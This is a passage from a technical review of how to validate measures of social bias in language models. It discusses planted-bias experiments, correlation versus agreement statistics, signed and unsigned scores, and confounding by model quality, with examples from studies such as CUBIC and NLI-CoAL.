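The second requirement can also be applied to the percentage scores from CrowS-Pairs and AUL, which fail it because a model gets 50 if it strongly favours the stereotype in half the pairs and strongly favours the anti-stereotype in the rest. However, the requirement is very strict. In practice no model has exactly equal similarities for every word, and the definition doesn't limit how biased a model with a score near the no-bias value can be. The definition also concerns bias in the geometry of word vectors, which may not match bias in what the model writes.

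### Comparing a biased model with an unbiased one

A more practical check on range is to score one model that is known to be biased and one that is not. *Bias Silhouette Analysis* (Spliethöver and Wachsmuth, 2021) introduced a method of this kind for measures that use word lists. The method also tests how much a score depends on the words in the lists.

Spliethöver and Wachsmuth start with a small random subset of a word list, compute the bias score, and then add a few words at a time, recomputing the score each time until the list is complete. They repeat this 100 times and plot the lowest and highest score for each subset size. The area between these two curves is the model's "silhouette". A narrow silhouette means that the choice of words has little effect on the bias score. The robustness score is the share of the possible area that the silhouette leaves uncovered, so 1 is the best value.

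The accuracy score compares the two models using the area between their average scores over all subset sizes, relative to the largest possible area. It is 0.5 if the measure gives both models the same average score, 1 if it gives the unbiased model the minimum score and the biased model the maximum, and below 0.5 if it rates the unbiased model as more biased. A value of 0.60 means the gap between the models covers a fifth of the bias scale.

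Spliethöver and Wachsmuth's biased model was GloVe, a set of word vectors with well-documented biases. Their unbiased model was Numberbatch, whose developers had deliberately reduced its bias. They tested WEAT and two other measures, the Embedding Coherence Test (ECT) and Relative Negative Sentiment Bias (RNSB), on gender, ethnicity and religion. Each range in the table covers two results, one from varying the words for the groups and one from varying the words for the associated concepts.

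| Type of bias | ECT accuracy | RNSB accuracy | WEAT accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.48–0.49 | 0.72–0.79 | 0.60–0.61 |
| Ethnicity | 0.54 | 0.58–0.61 | 0.60–0.61 |
| Religion | 0.54 | 0.60–0.61 | 0.54 |

Except for RNSB on gender, the two models' scores on each measure differed by no more than about a fifth of that measure's scale. Robustness scores ranged from 0.57 to 1.00 and could differ sharply between models. For example, when the concept words for ethnicity were varied, RNSB had a robustness of 1.00 on Numberbatch and 0.59 on GloVe.

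The low accuracy scores are hard to interpret. Spliethöver and Wachsmuth acknowledge that the measures may be poor or that the two models may differ less than expected, since nobody knows the true bias of either. The models were also built with different algorithms, so a gap between their scores need not be due to bias. The researchers suggest training reference models on deliberately biased and unbiased data in future work. An existing series of bias-controlled models already includes such models, all with the same architecture and amount of training.

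The two methods are useful together because they respond to different faults. With only two models, a correlation is always 1 or −1 unless they tie, so it doesn't measure the size of the gap between them. If the invented measures above run from 0 for no bias to 1, the narrow one would get an accuracy of 0.505, barely better than a measure that gives both models the same score. The false-alarm measure would get 0.80, but so would a measure that correctly gave the unbiased model 0 and gave the most biased one 0.60. The zero point therefore has to be checked separately from the accuracy score.

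### Correlation is not agreement

Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, objected to medical researchers' habit of using a correlation coefficient to show that two instruments agree. They measured how fast 17 people could breathe out, using a large and a small flow meter. The correlation between the two meters' readings was 0.94, but the small meter could be expected to read anywhere from about 80 litres per minute below the large one to 76 above it, which they considered unacceptable for clinical use.

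They calculated this range, the "limits of agreement", from the difference between each person's two readings. The limits are the average difference plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations, which should include 95% of the differences if they follow a bell curve. The limits are in the instrument's units, so a doctor can judge whether the error matters.

Bland and Altman also point out that a correlation depends on the range of the true quantity. The correlation was 0.94 for everyone, but 0.88 for people with readings below 500 litres per minute and 0.90 for those above. The same applies to planted bias. Suppose a score equals the bias level plus random error with a standard deviation of 0.2. With eleven evenly spaced levels from 0 to 1, the expected Pearson coefficient is about 0.85. With eleven such levels from 0 to 0.3, it is about 0.43, even though the measure is equally precise. Planting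 extreme levels therefore makes any measure look better, and coefficients from studies with different ranges of levels are not comparable.

Rank coefficients also do not measure agreement. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* gives an example in which two raters' values had a Spearman coefficient of 0.93. The coefficient was 0.94 in a modified version of the data, where one rater's values were higher than the other's at the low end and lower at the high end.

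Bland and Altman wrote about comparing two imperfect instruments. They distinguish this from calibration, where someone measures known quantities and compares the results with the true values. Planting bias is closer to calibration because the researcher chooses the levels. But calibration requires the error of each reading, which a correlation doesn't measure. In the worked example, the errors (score minus level) are 0.10, −0.09, −0.27, −0.40, −0.35 and −0.05, so the measure overstates the bias of the unbiased model and badly understates moderate bias. Limits of agreement would be a poor summary because the errors follow a pattern.

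For a single number that reflects agreement, there is Lin's concordance coefficient, introduced in *A concordance correlation coefficient to evaluate reproducibility* (1989). It measures how close the points lie to the line on which score and level are equal. Vallejos (2026), in *Agreement coefficients for continuous variables*, gives it as

ρ_c = 2S_bs / [S_b² + S_s² + (b̄ − s̄)²]

Here S_b² and S_s² are the variances of the levels and the scores, and S_bs is their covariance, Σ(bᵢ − b̄)(sᵢ − s̄)/(n − 1). The coefficient is 1 only if every score equals its level. It is also the product of Pearson's coefficient and a correction factor:

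C_b = 2 / (v + 1/v + u²)

where v is the standard deviation of the levels divided by that of the scores, and u is the difference between the averages divided by the square root of the product of the standard deviations. If the scores have the same spread and average as the levels, v is 1, u is 0 and the factor is 1. A difference in spread or average makes it smaller.

| Measure | Pearson | Spearman | Lin |
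|---|---|---|---|
| Score equal to the level | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Narrow measure (0.500 to 0.510) | 1 | 1 | 0.02 |
| False-alarm measure (0.40 to 1.00) | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Worked example | 0.86 | 1 | 0.76 |
| Percentage rising evenly from 50 to 100 | 1 | 1 | 0.002 |

The last row shows the main difficulty with Lin's coefficient. The measure rises evenly from its no-bias value to its maximum, which is ideal, but its coefficient is almost 0 because its scores are percentages and the levels are fractions. *Maximum Agreement Linear Predictors* (2023) defines Lin's coefficient only for quantities in the same units. Converting the percentage with (score − 50)/50 would raise the coefficient to 1. Most bias measures have no natural conversion, though, because no theory predicts in what share of test pairs a model trained on 70% male sentences should favour the stereotype. Lin's coefficient also merges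 different faults, so the false-alarm measure and the worked example have similar values for quite different reasons.

Its best use is therefore to compare quantities on the same scale, such as a bias score computed on a full set of sentence pairs and the same score computed on a smaller sample. For planted bias, a plot of scores against levels is more informative, and it can also serve as a calibration curve. If the scores are in perfect order, a researcher can read off the level that corresponds to each score, which corrects a wrong zero or scale for that base model. This works badly for the narrow measure, because stretching its range to run from 0 to 1 also multiplies its random error by a hundred.

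### When order is enough

Choosing the less biased of two models, or the best of several versions produced during training, requires only the order of their scores, not the scores' zero point or spacing. The measure must still be comparable across the candidates, which is more plausible for versions of one model than for models with different designs.

Even then, the coefficient can make the choice look safer than it is. With the third and fourth scores swapped, the measure in the worked example orders 14 of 15 pairs correctly (93%), but most of those pairs are easy because the models are far apart. It orders four of the five pairs of neighbouring levels correctly (80%), and the candidates in a real choice are more likely to be close together, as neighbours are.

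A measure can rank models in the correct order and still be unsuitable for a threshold, such as a rule that a company may release a model only if it scores below 0.15. Two measures in the worked example have a Spearman coefficient of 1. Under this rule, one would pass the model with a bias level of 0.4, which scores 0.13. The other, the false-alarm measure, would reject every model, including the unbiased one.

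Rank order also cannot show how much bias a treatment has removed. Suppose a treatment cuts a model's bias level by 75%, from 0.8 to 0.2. The narrow measure falls by about 1%, from 0.508 to 0.502, while the false-alarm measure falls by 41%, from 0.88 to 0.52.

The claim that bias is gone needs the most support, because it depends entirely on whether a score of zero means no bias. Schröder and colleagues list several studies that used WEAT to evaluate methods for removing bias. A high WEAT effect size with a low p-value is evidence of a stereotype, but a low effect size is weak evidence that there is none, because opposite biases can cancel and WEAT does not detect a bias shared by all the words. To show that bias is gone, a researcher needs a measure whose no-bias value is trustworthy and an estimate of how much planted bias could be present without moving the score noticeably away from that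 value.

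## Whether the score should rise steadily with the planted level

A high correlation with the bias level speaks for a measure only if a good measure's score should keep rising as the level rises. This is the monotonicity assumption. It covers two separate links, because the researcher sets the training mix while the measure responds to the model:

training mix → bias of the model → score

The link between the planted level and the model's bias can bend, flatten or reverse, and so can the link between the model's bias and the score. If the model's bias rises with every step in the planted level, and the score rises with the model's bias, all the rank coefficients are 1. A low coefficient does not show which link failed. Both links can also fail and still give a high coefficient, because two reversals cancel. For example, the coefficient would still be 1 if a coding error swapped the male and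 female training sets and the measure also scored bias in the wrong direction.

In the 2023 test the first link bent near both ends, where the models overshot the mix, but it did not reverse. Sudden jumps are also possible. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports that what a model learns from one part of its training data can change abruptly as that part's share changes. The paper studies knowledge, not bias, but if bias behaved the same way, all the levels on one side of the jump would produce nearly identical models, and their order would be random.

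The second link is nearly flat when a score mostly reflects something other than gender. Pikuliak, Beňová and Bachratý (2023), in *In-Depth Look at Word Filling Societal Bias Measures*, found such a score with StereoSet's gender items, in which the two options usually differ in a descriptive word such as "strong" or "weak". They swapped the gender of the person described and scored the items again. RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, preferred the stereotyped word in 71% of the original items and in 64% of the swapped ones, where the word no longer fits the stereotype. Its preferences on the original and swapped items had a correlation of 0.95. One reason is that the stereotyped words tend to be more common. Changing the gender mix can change only the small part of such a score that depends on gender.

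### Signed and unsigned scores

A signed score gives the direction of a bias as well as its size. For example, *Judging the Judges* (2026), a study of language models that grade answers, takes the probability that the grader prefers a target answer and subtracts the probability that it prefers the other answer. The researchers fix the target in advance (the longer answer, when they test for length bias), so a positive score always indicates the bias they are testing for.

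For the gender mix, the natural signed score is the male share minus the female share, *b* − (1 − *b*) = 2*b* − 1. The unsigned version is |2*b* − 1|. A model that reproduced its training mix exactly would get these scores:

| *b* | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | −1 | −0.6 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Unsigned | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |

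A measure with no error can look useless, good or perfect depending on which planted levels the researcher includes. The unsigned score measures the size of the imbalance exactly. But over the eleven levels of the 2023 test, its Pearson, Spearman and Kendall coefficients with *b* are all 0, because the score falls as *b* rises to 0.5 and then rises by the same amounts. All three coefficients are 1 on the levels from 0.5 to 1, and Pearson's is 0.80 on the levels from 0.3 to 1.

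The coefficient also depends on where the model is neutral, which need not be at *b* = 0.5. Suppose a model initially preferred "he" so strongly that it became neutral at *b* = 0.4. A perfect unsigned score, |*b* − 0.4|, would then have a Pearson coefficient of 0.49 with *b* over all eleven levels, and a reader would probably think it was a mediocre measure.

Some existing measures drop the sign. De Vassimon Manela and colleagues average absolute values when they compute skew, because they want only the extent of the bias. They report a skew of 61.2 for DistilBERT and 9.2 for RoBERTa, but DistilBERT favours "he" and RoBERTa favours "she". If models are ordered from most female-biased to most male-biased, RoBERTa should rank below a neutral model, but its unsigned skew would rank it above.

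When a signed score is averaged over many items, opposite biases cancel. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) therefore reports both signed and unsigned versions for reward models, which score the answers of other models during training. The signed version is the average gender gap across occupations, and the unsigned version is the average size of that gap. Comparing them helps distinguish a general lean towards one gender from a stereotype that depends on the occupation. If a model favours men by 0.3 for engineers and women by 0.3 for nurses, the signed average is 0 and the unsigned average is 0.3. If it favours men by 0.3 for both occupations, both averages are 0.3.

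The direction of the measured bias can depend on the test. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) compares ten bias audits on the same ten frontier models. Audits that forced the models to choose found a preference for women, while those based on free text or on linking pronouns to people found male stereotypes. This disagreement would not show up in unsigned scores, which measure only the size of a bias.

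### How a stereotype percentage can miss a gender lean

Of the five measures in the 2023 test, only the template score has a sign that shows the direction of gender bias, with positive values meaning a tilt towards men. The other four measure how often the stereotyped sentence wins, as a percentage, and Kaneko and colleagues do not mention reorienting them so that higher means more male. If they used the percentages as defined, the formula creates a problem, which they do not discuss.

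Let *m* be the share of pairs in which the stereotyped sentence contains the male word, as in "He is an engineer". In the rest, such as "She is a nurse", it contains the female word. Now take a model with a gender lean but no stereotypes, which prefers the male sentence with the same probability *p* whatever the occupation. It picks the stereotyped sentence with probability *p* in the engineer pairs and 1 − *p* in the nurse pairs, so

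expected score = 100 × [*mp* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *p*)] = 100 × [(1 − *m*) + (2*m* − 1)*p*]

If *m* is 0.5, the score is 50 whatever the value of *p*. A model that always prefers the male sentence and a model that always prefers the female one both get 50, which is supposed to mean no bias. Pikuliak and colleagues raise a similar objection to the 50% standard, doubting that a model should count as unbiased for being half misogynistic and half misandristic.

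If *m* is not 0.5, the make-up of the test set determines the sign of the correlation. With *m* = 0.55, the expected score rises from 45 to 55 as the model goes from fully female to fully male, and the correlation with *p* is 1. With *m* = 0.45, the expected score for the same models falls from 55 to 45, and the correlation is −1.

Real models also have stereotypes, so their preference for the male sentence varies with the occupation. Write *p*₁ for the probability in the engineer pairs and *p*₂ for the probability in the nurse pairs. With equal numbers of each,

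expected score = 50 + 50 × (*p*₁ − *p*₂)

At the ends of the mix, both probabilities approach 0 or both approach 1, so the gap between them closes and the score returns to 50. The word frequencies used earlier for "nurse" and "engineer" illustrate this. Suppose that for each occupation, the model prefers the male sentence at a rate equal to the share of male sentences in its training data about that occupation.

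| *b* | Prefers "he", engineer pairs | Prefers "he", nurse pairs | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 50.0 |
| 0.1 | 25% | 1% | 61.9 |
| 0.3 | 56% | 5% | 75.9 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 10% | 82.5 |
| 0.7 | 88% | 21% | 83.5 |
| 0.9 | 96% | 50% | 73.2 |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 50.0 |

The score correctly summarizes how differently the model treats the two occupations. Yet over all eleven levels, its Pearson coefficient with *b* is only 0.23 and its Spearman coefficient is 0.29. Several coefficients in the 2023 test are about this size. This doesn't prove that they have the same cause, because the example is invented and the real test set may not be evenly divided.

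The mix of gender pairs may be quite uneven. Pikuliak and colleagues point out that the CrowS-Pairs workers first wrote a stereotyped sentence about a marginalised group, such as "Women don't know how to drive", and then changed the group to a non-marginalised one. For gender, this suggests an *m* below 0.5 and a score that falls as *b* rises. However, all sixteen coefficients for the pair-based measures in the 2023 test are positive. Perhaps the gender pairs are more mixed than this account implies, or the researchers did reverse the scores, or something other than the gender lean changed the scores. The paper does not give enough detail to tell.

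Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, cleaned the gender items of both datasets and also found that the stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences were often swapped, especially in CrowS-Pairs. Their other repairs bring *m* closer to 0.5. For example, a StereoSet item described somebody's mother as either "nurturing" or "masculine". They replaced it with two pairs that compare "mother" with "father", one for each adjective. The stereotype favours "mother" in one pair and "father" in the other, so a general lean towards either word cancels out. This improves the measurement of stereotypes, but makes the measure harder to test with a mix that mostly plants such a lean.

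### Why unsigned scores rarely reach zero

Ten tosses of a fair coin usually don't give exactly five heads, and an unsigned score counts any departure from five as imbalance. Sun (2026), in *From Language to Country to Valence*, calculated the size of this effect for an audit of six language models on 12,000 Reddit posts in four languages. Each model chose ten times per item between a stereotyped and a counter-stereotyped option. If it chose the stereotyped one *X* times out of *k*, the item's score was

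2 × |*X* − *k*/2| / *k*

The score is 0 for a five–five split and 1 for ten identical choices, whether all stereotyped or all counter-stereotyped. If the model chose at random with equal probability, the average score would be 63/256, or about 0.246, and three quarters of the items would score above 0. That average would be 0.50 with two choices per item and 0.08 with a hundred.

A mild bias barely raises the score above this floor. With ten choices per item, the expected score is 0.258 for a model that picks the stereotyped option 55% of the time and 0.294 for one that picks it 60% of the time. At 80% the expected score is 0.603, almost exactly the true imbalance of 0.6. The second link is therefore nearly flat around the neutral point even when the measure works as designed, which makes it hard to order the models there in a correlation test.

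In Sun's results, the average for each of the three open-weight models is above the floor of 0.246 in every language, while 11 of the 12 averages for the three proprietary models are below it. Averages well below the floor suggest that the ten choices were not independent, and Sun recommends checking for this. For instance, a model that always picked the first option would score exactly 0 if the two orders appeared equally often.

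Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that the problem extends to measures of how much a model's performance varies between groups. When the groups are truly equal, noise can only push an unsigned gap upwards. For the variance between groups, they give the exact excess:

expected variance = true variance + average squared standard error of the groups' results

In one of their simulations, a model is 80% accurate for each of 100 groups of 50 people. The true variance between groups is 0, but noise adds 0.8 × 0.2 / 50 = 0.0032, a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points. They subtract an estimate of this excess, and make a further correction when they resample the data to get a 95% interval. In 1,000 runs, the interval contained the true value 99.7% of the time with both corrections and never without any correction.

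A floor that is the same for every model does not change their order, but a floor that varies with the bias level can. For example, if the more biased models refused more questions, their scores would be based on fewer valid answers. That would raise their floor and increase the correlation for a reason unrelated to bias.

### Two tests with image classifiers

Méndez, Bontempo and colleagues (2025) got much higher correlations with a signed score in *CUBIC*. Their classifiers are a single layer on top of CLIP, a model that turns images and texts into vectors in a shared space. One task, from the Waterbirds dataset, is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and a classifier can rely on the background instead of the bird. To score this bias, they add the concept "water background" to the text "bird" and compute how closely the resulting shift in the vector points towards one of the two classes.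 The score is a cosine between −1 and 1.

They planted the bias by discarding images. The planted level, θ, is the number of images whose background doesn't match the class, divided by the number whose background does. At θ = 0, every bird of the chosen class is on water and every other bird is on land. They used six values of θ from 0 to 0.4 and linked water to each class in turn, which gave twelve biased training sets.

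They then measured each classifier's bias directly, by how much its accuracy on the two classes changed with the background, on a scale from −100 to 100. The Spearman coefficient between this measured bias and the score was 0.99. They repeated the test on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, with more than 4,000 training sets that linked attributes such as hats and smiles. The coefficient exceeded 0.95 in almost 80% of cases.

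Because the researchers used the measured bias and not θ, these coefficients test only the second link. The results for one of the Waterbirds classes show why the distinction matters (θ = 1 is a set without a planted link):

| θ | Measured bias | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.1 | 0.133 |
| 0.05 | 49.3 | 0.129 |
| 0.1 | 53.3 | 0.128 |
| 0.15 | 42.7 | 0.127 |
| 0.2 | 37.8 | 0.116 |
| 0.4 | 20.6 | 0.084 |
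| 1 | 2.1 | 0.045 |

Of the classifiers trained at θ = 0.05 and θ = 0.1, the one with the weaker planted link was more biased, the reverse of the expected order. Méndez and colleagues suggest that chance in training or variation in the data may have caused this. The score falls at every step of θ, so its rank correlation with θ is a perfect −1, which would have hidden the reversal.

The table also has a nearly flat stretch, where the measured bias drops from 74.1 to 42.7 but the score only drops from 0.133 to 0.127. A score near zero does not always mean a bias near zero either. With water linked to the other class, one classifier had a measured bias of −11.4 and a score of −0.002. The measure would do much worse without the sign, because a score of size 0.084 went with a bias of 20.6 towards one class and of 72.3 towards the other. The setting is also easy, because the score is computed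 from the same direction that the classifier uses to separate the classes. No measure of a language model's bias has such direct access.

Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues (2025) used unsigned measures in *Biased Heritage* and found much less regular curves. They trained networks to recognise seven facial expressions while controlling the share of women, or of White people, in the training images. Their level *f* runs from −1 (nobody from the group) through 0 (equal shares for all groups) to 1 (only that group), in steps of 0.2. They varied the share equally for every expression in one experiment, only for happy faces in another, and in opposite directions for angry and sad faces in a third. This gave 66 training sets and, with three runs on each, 198 models.

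For gender, the model bias scores rose fairly evenly with distance from *f* = 0 in the angry-and-sad experiment. In the happy-faces experiment, they rose slowly at first, then sharply near the extremes. When the share was the same for every expression, two of the seven measures were almost flat from *f* = −0.6 to 0.6, and several others dipped at −0.2 instead of reaching their lowest point at 0.

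The curves for race were lopsided. In the happy-faces experiment, three measures hardly changed below *f* = 0 but doubled by *f* = 1. Removing White people from the happy faces leaves four groups, while removing everyone else leaves only one, so equal distances from the neutral point are different amounts of bias.

The researchers correlated the model scores with unsigned measures of bias in the training sets, which avoids a V-shaped curve. But some of those measures also reverse at the extremes. Evenness measures cover only the groups that are present, and a single group counts as perfectly even, so one such measure gives a set with 90% women a bias of 0.4 and a set with 100% women a bias of 0. In the experiment with equal shares across expressions, evenness correlated weakly with all the model measures. When the researchers dropped the two extreme mixes, the evenness measures became almost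 identical to the general measures of representation.

The best model measure in that experiment was overall disparity, which averages how far each group's recognition rate falls below that of the best-recognised group. Its Spearman coefficient with one of the general measures was 0.83 across all the levels, and its coefficients were above 0.68 without the extremes. The narrower range alone would be expected to lower the coefficients somewhat. The results for evenness changed more, because including the two extreme levels, out of eleven, had made a usable standard look unrelated to the models' bias.

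### Finding and handling a bend

The simplest precaution is to plot the scores against the levels, with one point per model. A V-shaped curve and a shapeless cloud can both have a correlation of 0, but they look different on a plot. Plotting the manipulation check beside the scores helps to locate the fault. If the check rises steadily and the score does not, the first link is probably sound, and either the measure is poor or it measures a different kind of bias from the one planted.

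For an unsigned score, the researcher can split the series at the neutral point and compute a coefficient for each side. A perfect score gives −1 below the neutral point and 1 above it. The researcher should determine the neutral point from the manipulation check, for instance as the level at which the model gives "he" and "she" equal probability. The drawback is that each coefficient uses only about half the models.

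Correlating the score with the distance from the neutral point allows all the models to be analysed together. A perfect unsigned score then gets a correlation of 1 if the neutral point is right. If the model is neutral at 0.4 but the researcher assumes 0.5, Pearson's coefficient falls to 0.83. This method also treats equal distances on the two sides as equal bias, which was wrong for race in the facial-expression study.

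For measures that use sentence pairs, a better solution is to report *p*₁ and *p*₂ separately. Their average measures the gender lean and should rise with the share of male sentences. Their difference measures the stereotype, and testing it fairly requires models with different amounts of planted stereotype. Both can be computed from the same model outputs as the usual percentage.

With several models at each level, a researcher can also test for a trend. The Jonckheere–Terpstra test takes every pair of models from different levels and counts how often the one with the higher level has the higher score. It then compares this count with the count expected if the levels were unrelated to the scores. A significant result is evidence of an overall rise but does not rule out a reversal, since scores that climb over nine levels and drop over the last two would easily pass the test. To detect a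 reversal, the researcher can run the test separately on each side of a suspected turning point. The researcher has to choose that point before looking at the scores, because a search for the best split will find an apparent reversal even in random numbers.

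## Telling bias apart from ordinary mistakes

A score can rise with each increase in the planted level of bias without measuring bias. If training on a more biased mix also makes a model worse at its ordinary task, a measure that only detects poor task performance will also get a high correlation. Researchers can check for this afterwards with a partial correlation that controls for task performance, or build the series of models so that bias and task performance do not change together.

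### When quality falls as bias rises

Suppose a model trains on ordinary text at level 0 and only on a few thousand near-identical stereotyped sentences at level 1. The second model will probably be both more biased and worse at language. Any score that counts errors will then rise with the level, whether or not the errors involve a stereotype.

The 2023 gender mix is less exposed to this problem because its text is equally one-sided at level 0 and level 1. Damage from one-sided text should therefore be similar at both levels and correlate little with *b*. However, Kaneko and colleagues report no check of general quality across their eleven models, and BERT's odd choices for a blanked subject may be a sign of some damage.

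A loss of quality can also lower a bias score, because a model's percentage score moves closer to the no-bias value of 50 as the model gets closer to guessing. *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (2021) found that most methods for removing bias made models worse at language modelling, which left it unclear whether some of them had reduced bias. Kumar (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, found that each of ten models had a lower average stereotype score in each of seven other languages than in English, but warns that noisier measurement, or preferences that cancel out, could produce the same drop as weaker stereotypes.

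If the researcher also measures each model's loss of quality, *q*, for instance as the rise in its error rate on ordinary text, a partial correlation can adjust for it:

r_bs·q = (r_bs − r_bq × r_sq) / √[(1 − r_bq²)(1 − r_sq²)]

Here r_bs is the correlation between level and score, and the other two are their correlations with *q*. The result is the correlation between level and score after subtracting from each what a straight-line fit on *q* predicts.

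If a measure's score depends only on quality loss, and quality loss has a correlation of 0.9 with both the score and the level, then the correlation between score and level is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. This is higher than any of the twenty coefficients in the 2023 test. The partial correlation, however, is 0, because the numerator of its formula is 0.81 − 0.81. If the score instead had a correlation of 0.95 with the level, with the other two values unchanged, the partial correlation would be 0.74.

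### Why the adjustment can mislead

The adjustment works fully only if *q* is measured without error. If the reliability of *q* (the share of its measured variation that reflects the true quantity) is 0.8, both correlations with *q* in the example fall from 0.90 to about 0.80, and the partial correlation is 0.46 instead of 0. A measure that does not respond to bias would then appear to respond to it. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, found that the rate of such false positives can approach 100% when samples are large and reliability is moderate.

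*Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* (Zoh, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) shows that if only the controlled variable is noisy, the false correlation always shrinks as that variable's reliability improves. This is roughly the case here because the researcher sets the level and knows it exactly. Testing each model's quality on more items is therefore always worthwhile.

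The opposite problem is that worse comprehension can itself make a model more stereotyped, and better measurement does not help with this. In *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias*, Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues (2026) inserted typical mistakes of English learners into test questions and gave the questions to five open-weight models. On WinoBias, the models had to decide which of two people a pronoun referred to. The bias score was the accuracy on sentences that fit the stereotype minus the accuracy on those that contradict it.

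With mistakes in about 30% of the words, accuracy fell by an average of 4.8 points on the stereotyped sentences and 9.8 points on the others, so the bias score rose by 5.0. Random guessing would have narrowed the gap, because it pulls both accuracies towards 50%. On questions where no stereotype suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by at most 4.6 points. The models seem to have relied on the stereotype when they could not parse the sentence.

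Marcuzzi and colleagues measured poor comprehension by the loss on stereotyped sentences. This loss had a correlation of 0.76 with the increase in bias across models, error types and error rates. The bias increase is calculated by subtracting the same loss, so noise in the loss would have lowered the correlation. However, they damaged the questions rather than the models, so poor training may not have the same effect.

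A sound measure can fail the adjusted test if a loss of comprehension itself makes a model more biased. Suppose that the planted mix harms comprehension, the loss of comprehension increases bias, and the score measures that bias perfectly. If the correlation is 0.9 at each of the first two links, the three coefficients are again 0.9, 0.9 and 0.81, and the partial correlation is 0. The measure that detects only bad models gives the same numbers, so the researcher needs a different set of models to separate the two cases, because no further calculation with these numbers can do it.

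### Two kinds of wrong answer

Anantaprayoon, Kaneko and Okazaki built such a set in *Evaluating Gender Bias of Pre-trained Language Models in Natural Language Inference*. In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither, in which case the right answer is "neutral". For example:

- Premise: The nurse is playing tennis.
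- Hypothesis: The woman is playing tennis.

The premise does not give the nurse's gender, so the right answer is "neutral". A model that answers "entailment" has followed the stereotype that nurses are women. "Contradiction" is also wrong, but the stereotype does not explain that mistake.

Dev, Li and colleagues (2019) introduced inference as a test of bias in *On Measuring and Mitigating Biased Inferences of Word Embeddings*. Given the premise "The driver owns a cabinet", one of their models leaned towards "entailment" for "The man owns a cabinet" (0.497) and "contradiction" for "The woman owns a cabinet" (0.654). They generated over two million pairs for which "neutral" is the right answer and reported the share that a model labels neutral, which they called Fraction Neutral. A value of 1 would mean no bias, and their BERT model scored 0.397.

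This score counts every wrong answer as bias. But Dev and colleagues noted that when a model inferred from a sentence about a rude person that the person was Uzbekistani, the cause could be either model error or an underlying bias.

Anantaprayoon and colleagues sorted the test pairs into three sets according to which wrong answer a stereotype would produce:

| Set | Premise is about | Hypothesis is about | Biased answer |
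|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-stereotypical | a nurse | a woman | entailment |
| Anti-stereotypical | a nurse | a man | contradiction |
| Non-stereotypical | an accountant | a man | entailment or contradiction |

Write *e*, *c* and *n* for the shares of "entailment", "contradiction" and "neutral" answers, with the subscripts p, a and n for the three sets. The researchers turned Fraction Neutral round so that a higher score means more bias:

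Fraction Neutral = 1 − (number of "neutral" answers in all three sets) / (total number of items)

Their own score, NLI-CoAL (for "considering all labels"), counts only the answers in the last column of the table:

NLI-CoAL = [e_p + c_a + (1 − n_n)] / 3

### Keeping the number of errors fixed

To compare the two scores, Anantaprayoon and colleagues took BERT models that could already do the inference task in English, Japanese or Chinese, and trained them further at eleven bias levels. Each training set had 30,000 items. Half had non-stereotypical occupations and the correct label, "neutral". The other half had wrong labels at every level, and only the kind of error changed. A share *b* of these had the biased label, and the rest had the labels swapped, so that "nurse" contradicted "woman" and entailed "man".

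At *b* = 0.3, for example, a training set had 4,500 biased items and 10,500 items with swapped labels. At *b* = 0.8, it had 12,000 biased items and 3,000 with swapped labels. The total is 15,000 in both cases, so a measure that only counts errors cannot track changes in *b*.

The ideal result follows from the formulas. Suppose that a model reproduces its training labels exactly and that the three test sets are the same size, as they were here (200 items each). On the pro-stereotypical set, it answers "entailment" for a share *b* of the items and "contradiction" for the rest. On the anti-stereotypical set these shares are reversed. It never answers "neutral" on either set and always does on the third. Therefore

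Fraction Neutral = 1 − (0 + 0 + 1)/3 = 2/3

NLI-CoAL = (*b* + *b* + 0)/3 = 2*b*/3

Fraction Neutral should be the same at every level, which leaves its correlation undefined, while NLI-CoAL should rise in a straight line from 0 to 2/3. The Pearson coefficients were close to this:

| Language | Fraction Neutral | NLI-CoAL |
|---|---|---|
| English | −0.263 | 0.999 |
| Japanese | none (the score never changed) | 1.000 |
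| Chinese | −0.535 | 0.997 |

Anantaprayoon and colleagues attribute the negative coefficients for Fraction Neutral to tiny changes in a nearly constant score, although they mark the English one as statistically significant. A calculation supports their explanation. If one of the 600 test items switched to "neutral" at *b* = 1 and nothing else changed at any level, the coefficient would be −0.50. The negative coefficients therefore do not mean that Fraction Neutral measures bias backwards.

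The design holds the amount of error in the training data constant, which a partial correlation could not do. But swapped labels might still do more damage than the same number of stereotyped ones, because they contradict what a model has learned from ordinary text. Scoring every model on ordinary inference questions would show whether they do.

Fraction Neutral was also certain to fail this comparison before any model was trained, because it does not distinguish the two kinds of wrong answer and the researchers held their sum constant. The result confirms a weakness in the formula but does not show how much that weakness matters in practice.

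For models that the researchers had trained only on ordinary inference data, the choice between the two scores made little difference within a language. Both scores ranked the five English models in the same order, and likewise the four Chinese models. For the five Japanese models, the two rankings differed in the order of two adjacent pairs.

### The Chinese models

The weakness did matter for comparisons between languages. Three of the four Chinese models had Fraction Neutral scores above 0.8, while the highest English score was 0.738, so the Chinese models were the most biased in the study by the older score. But they answered "contradiction" to almost everything. The large Chinese RoBERTa gave that answer for 94% of the pro-stereotypical items, 97% of the anti-stereotypical ones and 92% of the rest, so its answers hardly depended on whether the gender matched the occupation's stereotype.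 Anantaprayoon and colleagues suggest that the Chinese training data contained too few sentences with gendered words for the models to learn this kind of inference.

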